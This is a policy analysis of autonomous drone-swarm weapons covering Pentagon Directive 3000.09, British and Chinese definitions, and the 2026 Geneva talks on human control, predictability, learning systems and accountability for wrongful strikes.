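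According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create the Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. An internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes the approved mission, which covers rapid production, adaptation, combat power and cost but does not mention human judgement. This omission is not surprising in a mission statement, and Directive 3000.09 would bind the command as it does the rest of the department.

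The pressure would come from the pace of work, since a team that changes a drone's software every week has to decide every week how much of the testing to repeat. The Senate's bill includes a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests, so the organisation under pressure to field drones quickly would also help judge whether they were ready. The Pentagon has an independent testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang.

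### "Always in the loop"

Asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and said Directive 3000.09 itself takes the position that a human operator has always been in the loop.

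The directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 rewrite, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The directive provides a way to approve weapons that attack without further human action, and exempts some defensive ones from senior review.

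The official's statement and the doctrine are compatible if the statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes what may happen later. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, nor of any direct official denial. "Critical operational decisions" is a loose term. If the critical decision is to launch a swarm at an area, a human could be in the loop for that decision while software chose every vehicle to attack there. The claim that AI does not select targets is more specific, because fielding such a swarm would contradict it. But the claim comes from a press statement, and the department could change this practice without violating its published directive.

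### Britain and China

Britain also uses a flexible standard. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising in real time or by setting limits beforehand. A commander who gives a swarm an area and a time limit might meet the British standard, much as they might meet one that requires "appropriate levels" of judgement.

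In November 2024 the ministry turned its principles into internal rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). The rules require senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their organisations, and teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. They apply to AI across the ministry, not only in weapons. They would cover the army's eight-drone test bed if it used a learned scheduler for unarmed reconnaissance, whereas Directive 3000.09 would not apply to an equivalent American swarm.

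China, which displays very large swarms, has described autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the United States has. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons the talks should address: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, attack regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A swarm that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order would lack the third characteristic and so, on a strict reading, fall outside the Chinese description. The American directive would still class it as autonomous. The paper is a diplomatic position and does not show what rules Chinese commanders follow.

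### Update the definitions or replace them?

Just Security argues for updating the American definitions. Its hardest case is a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

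A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Other tanks, or vehicles that resemble them, may be in the same circle. The operator's selection then amounts to "tanks in this area", which the directive treats as a class rather than a specific group. The Pentagon could settle the case by making a selection expire when the group splits up or after a set time. A monitor on each drone could check the time limit.

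CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, extending the definition to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It argues that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike makes the lethal decision. Without the broader definition, reviewers might examine each drone separately and find that it attacks only its assigned target, without asking whether a person or a program chose that target.

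A strict reading of the current text already closes much of this gap. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen by a program has not been selected by an operator, and a swarm that attacks it is autonomous. The proposal would still help by making clear that the command software itself needs a review, especially when it directs drones from several manufacturers. But it would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That could include many programs that only sort images or recommend routes, too many for three senior officials to examine closely.

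Both proposals come from people who expect the armed forces to use more autonomy, and CSIS wants the United States to adopt it faster. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS he had drafted it to adapt to new technology. He was less worried about the update than Gallego was, but thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

A clearer definition of target selection would still leave open how carefully a person must select targets. Under the present definitions, an operator who glances at a list of 60 vehicles and approves it has selected all 60, so the swarm that attacks them counts as semi-autonomous.

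## The international dispute over human control and predictability

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The talks were the five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few of them can block measures that most support.

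Most delegations had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. An expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported.

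The drafting will presumably start from a non-binding text that the previous expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

### Which swarms the September text covers

The text concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said hours before its adoption that this description refers to what a system can do, not what its designers intended.

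He also explained that people have chosen a group of targets themselves if they identified a particular formation when planning the attack. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system is autonomous. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction with the phrase "specific target groups".

A learned scheduler (layer 4) alone therefore does not make a swarm autonomous under the September text or the directive. A swarm that can work from either a person's list of targets or a target category is harder to classify, because the chair's capability test seems to cover it even when a person has listed every target for a mission.

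### Control, direct or indirect

Campaigners want all weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase implies that a person must do more than press a button, but states have never agreed how much more. The Holy See has suggested that a supervisor must be able to call off the mission, that the operator must know every course of action the machine might take, and that the environment must be fully known. The second condition would be hard to meet with a neural network that directs 20 drones, because nobody can list everything the network might do.

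The United States objects to such phrases. In 2025 it told the expert group that "human judgment and control" was a new term, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment".

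The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a long argument among delegations about this change of word order. Israel thought the old order could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan worried that if "human" applied only to judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

Under the compromise, people exercise control "directly or indirectly", including through measures they take before the attack. Approving each strike is direct control, and setting a geographic boundary and a time limit is indirect control. The text could therefore permit a swarm to attack vehicles that nobody has looked at, as long as people have judged what measures the law of war requires.

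Norway thought that a decision before activation would not always be enough. It pointed to Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges attackers to take constant care and, as Norway reads it, to reassess when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to be able to act on a new judgement while the weapon operates. Singapore had objected to similar wording from Ireland because it seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict autonomy. Norway replied that if the law requires a judgement at some point, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Even this requirement is hard to meet when a swarm is being jammed. If a bus carrying civilians enters the area after the link has failed, an observer may see it and still be unable to stop the drones.

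The December draft also listed practical measures, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon in time. Israel described the measures as tools for specific circumstances, while Pakistan said they were not a menu for states to choose from at their convenience. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of war, pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time. Even if they became binding, two armies could comply while setting very different limits, such as one square kilometre for ten minutes and a whole valley for a day.

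### Predictable effects, unpredictable schedules

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A July 2026 draft kept this prohibition and added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls essential. In September the chair said he had kept and clarified terms in this part of the text that some delegations did not regard as agreed legal language. According to the United Nations transcript, he had also weakened a duty to ensure that people understand the weapons to a duty to ensure only that the weapons can be understood.

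The effects of an attack can be predictable even if the software's decisions are not. Suppose a commander selects five trucks on an empty road and sends five drones. Nobody may be able to predict which of the 120 ways to match drones with trucks a learned scheduler will choose, but the effect is almost the same whichever it chooses, because the drones attack the same five trucks. If the trucks are driving through villages, the order and timing of the attacks determine who is nearby when each drone strikes, so an unpredictable schedule makes the effects unpredictable too.

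The rule on effects therefore doesn't forbid learned policies as such. The behaviour that was hard to predict in stress tests matters legally when it changes who or what gets hurt. Singapore added that the law concerns expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. An army could use this point to excuse poor testing unless it has to show the basis for its expectations.

### Systems that learn

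The December draft's one explicit rule on learning was that a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". In September Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, arguing that lawful updates can happen within limits people set in advance. Türkiye stated that the rule would not stop a system from acting autonomously within parameters a person had already authorised.

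The rule seems to have been removed in the last hours before the report was adopted. When states discussed the report the following week, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the missing elements, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

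Most learned schedulers would have complied with the December rule, because their developers freeze the network before testing it. Retraining between flights is the more realistic worry, since a swarm's software could change every week without learning in real time. The December draft addressed this in a separate provision that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. France listed legal reviews of modified systems as missing too, and the United States said the group had needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications.

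China's 2018 paper listed learning beyond human expectations as one of five characteristics. China joined the consensus on the September text, which has no such condition. In a statement the following week, China welcomed the report and supported further rules for emerging technologies, but did not mention learning. China may return to its narrower description, because the agreed description leaves room for later changes.

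### What each side wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and those that people trigger by being present or close by, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the second kind would not risk attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out a bus carrying troops, which is a military objective only because of its present use and may be civilian again by the time a drone arrives.

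The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate such rules. It also asked the expert group to keep provisions on deactivation and on allowing only humans to change a system's targets and mission parameters, and it wants the word "human" to qualify both judgement and control (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

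The number of states that want a treaty depends on what they are asked to support. In August over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In November nearly 100 favoured negotiating a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), though LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) puts the number at over 100. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, wording that leaves more room for disagreement about its form. Among these states, Austria wants a protocol that draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, while Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments.

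Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It says existing law fully applies, human control matters, and each state should decide how to exercise that control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The United States wants the experts to explain in more detail how the current rules apply and states to share their practice voluntarily. India and Türkiye stressed in September that any text should not hinder legitimate research and development.

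### One swarm under each position

Suppose a commander authorises 20 drones to attack armoured vehicles within an area of six square kilometres for 30 minutes. Recognition software finds the vehicles, and a learned policy, frozen before launch, decides which drones go to which vehicle. An operator can recall the drones as long as the radio works. The table shows what each position implies for this case, although none of the parties holding these positions has ruled on it.

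| Position | Verdict on the swarm | What it would require or forbid |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 text | Can be permissible, but the text binds nobody | Human judgement about which measures the law requires; control may be indirect |
| Red Cross | Permissible if people can anticipate and limit the effects | Limits on area, time and number of attacks; no attacks on people, or on vehicles that are military only through their present use |
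| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | Forbidden unless people can meaningfully control it | Binding rules; only a human may change targets or mission limits; no attacks on people |
| United States | Permissible if it complies with existing law | Measures that suit the circumstances; its own directive also requires a senior review |
| Russia | Permissible if it complies with existing law | Human control in whatever form the state chooses |
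| China, by its 2018 description | Outside the description, because the drones obey a recall and do not learn in flight | No rules specific to autonomous weapons |

If the commander adds soldiers on foot to the approved targets, the rules proposed by the Red Cross and the campaigners would forbid the mission. The American and Russian positions would still allow it if the attack complied with existing law.

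The case also changes if the commander adds pickup trucks. An ordinary pickup carrying ammunition can be a lawful target, but it is not military by nature. The Red Cross would bar the software from choosing it, although a person could still select that particular truck. This limit would have kept the software from choosing the white Chevrolets in the Swarm Forge trial, even if it had labelled them as military vehicles. It would also seriously restrict an army in a war where both sides move supplies in civilian vehicles.

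Whether the campaigners would accept the original mission depends on how they apply "meaningful". A commander who knows the area, has seen tests of the policy in similar conditions and can recall the drones arguably has meaningful control. If jamming is likely, the recall may not work, and the case for meaningful control is much weaker.

### No time to ask

Singapore gave the example of air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds to respond and a person could not intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring human approval for every interception, but not against the Red Cross's proposals, which would allow software to attack missiles.

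When a swarm spends half an hour searching for vehicles, its operator runs short of time mainly because each added drone lengthens the queue of approval requests. An army could add operators or release the drones in smaller groups. Either would use up some of the staff or time that the swarm was meant to save, but approval would still be possible.

Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy, because adding operators does not help when the link is dead. The army must then either let the drones select targets or attack only targets that a person selected beforehand. States that consider existing law sufficient would allow autonomy in this case, while campaigners would forbid it. How much an army would lose by waiting depends on its alternatives, such as the fibre-optic drones used in Ukraine, which jamming does not affect, or terminal guidance towards a target that a person has already chosen.

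### Tired operators and consistent software

Russia argues that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm from attacks. Software does not get tired, frightened or angry, while operators in the experiments sometimes missed changes on a screen or gave approvals without paying attention. Replacing a careless approval with good software could save lives.

A network is also consistent in its mistakes, however. Suppose a crew and a network each judge 100 vehicles a day, and each is wrong about 2% of the time on average. The crew makes about two mistakes every day. The network might make none for 49 days and then misjudge all 100 vehicles on the first day of snow. Its errors would all fall in one place on one day, before anyone had reason to suspect the software.

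The comparison also needs error rates for people and machines on the same task in realistic conditions, and nobody has published such figures for any weapon used in Ukraine. Without them, Russia's argument is a plausible hypothesis. If true, it would support software that advises a person as much as software that replaces one, except where the communications link to that person fails.

### An act that nobody foresaw

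If a pilot attacks an ambulance, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and intended. No person chooses the ambulance when a learned policy sends a drone to attack it, even though engineers chose the reward, testers passed the software and a commander approved the area. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who causes deaths but cannot properly be blamed for them. Panama told the expert group that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that real accountability requires meaningful human control.

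Under the December draft, states and individuals always remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This principle does not identify which person is to blame. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who trusted a favourable test report in good faith would probably escape conviction, even if the state had to pay compensation.

The gap is smaller than the ambulance example suggests, because people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Suppose tests show that the recognition software labels one in 100 civilian vehicles as armoured. A commander who sends a swarm into an area with 200 civilian vehicles should expect about two wrongful attacks and can be held responsible for accepting that risk, as with inaccurate artillery. If nobody tested the software in snow, whoever approved its use in snow can be held responsible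 for that. Only failures that careful testing could not have revealed leave no one to blame, and hidden defects in ordinary weapons raise the same problem.

This reasoning depends on records of what the testers found, which version flew and who approved it. If developers retrain a swarm every week, those records can easily fall behind, so the responsibility argument has more force against hasty updates than against learning in general. Pakistan identified another weakness in a draft that let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack would be lawful. A commander could fulfil that duty by making the determination in good faith, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards.

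### Limits before launch or a veto at the end

The choice of area can reduce wrongful attacks far more than an operator's veto. In the example with 200 civilian vehicles, an alert operator with a veto might prevent one of the two expected wrongful attacks. Moving the mission to an area with four civilian vehicles would reduce the expected number from 2 to 0.04, even if no one were monitoring the swarm or the radio failed.

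Time limits have the same advantage. The December draft allows for weapons that deactivate or destroy themselves, and a drone can do that using its own clock. A 30-minute limit also restricts how outdated the commander's knowledge of the area can become, although civilians can drive into a six-square-kilometre area in far less time.

The chair had left the number of attacks out of the text, treating it as part of the broader "scale of operation", but Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted it mentioned as well. Norway described a limit after which the weapon would need a new authorisation. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, so the commander's 20 drones can hit at most 20 objects. If the commander releases five at a time and checks the results before sending more, a failure such as a fault in the recognition software can cause at most five wrongful attacks before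 someone has a chance to notice, even if nobody predicted it.

Limits set before launch cannot deal with a crew that climbs out of its vehicle to surrender, or an armoured ambulance that drives into the area. These cases need either someone watching who can intervene or a rule against sending the swarm where they are likely. Limits also depend on accurate information. The figure of four civilian vehicles has to come from reconnaissance, and if refugees started using the road an hour ago, the commander's estimate will be wrong and the swarm will attack them while staying within every limit.
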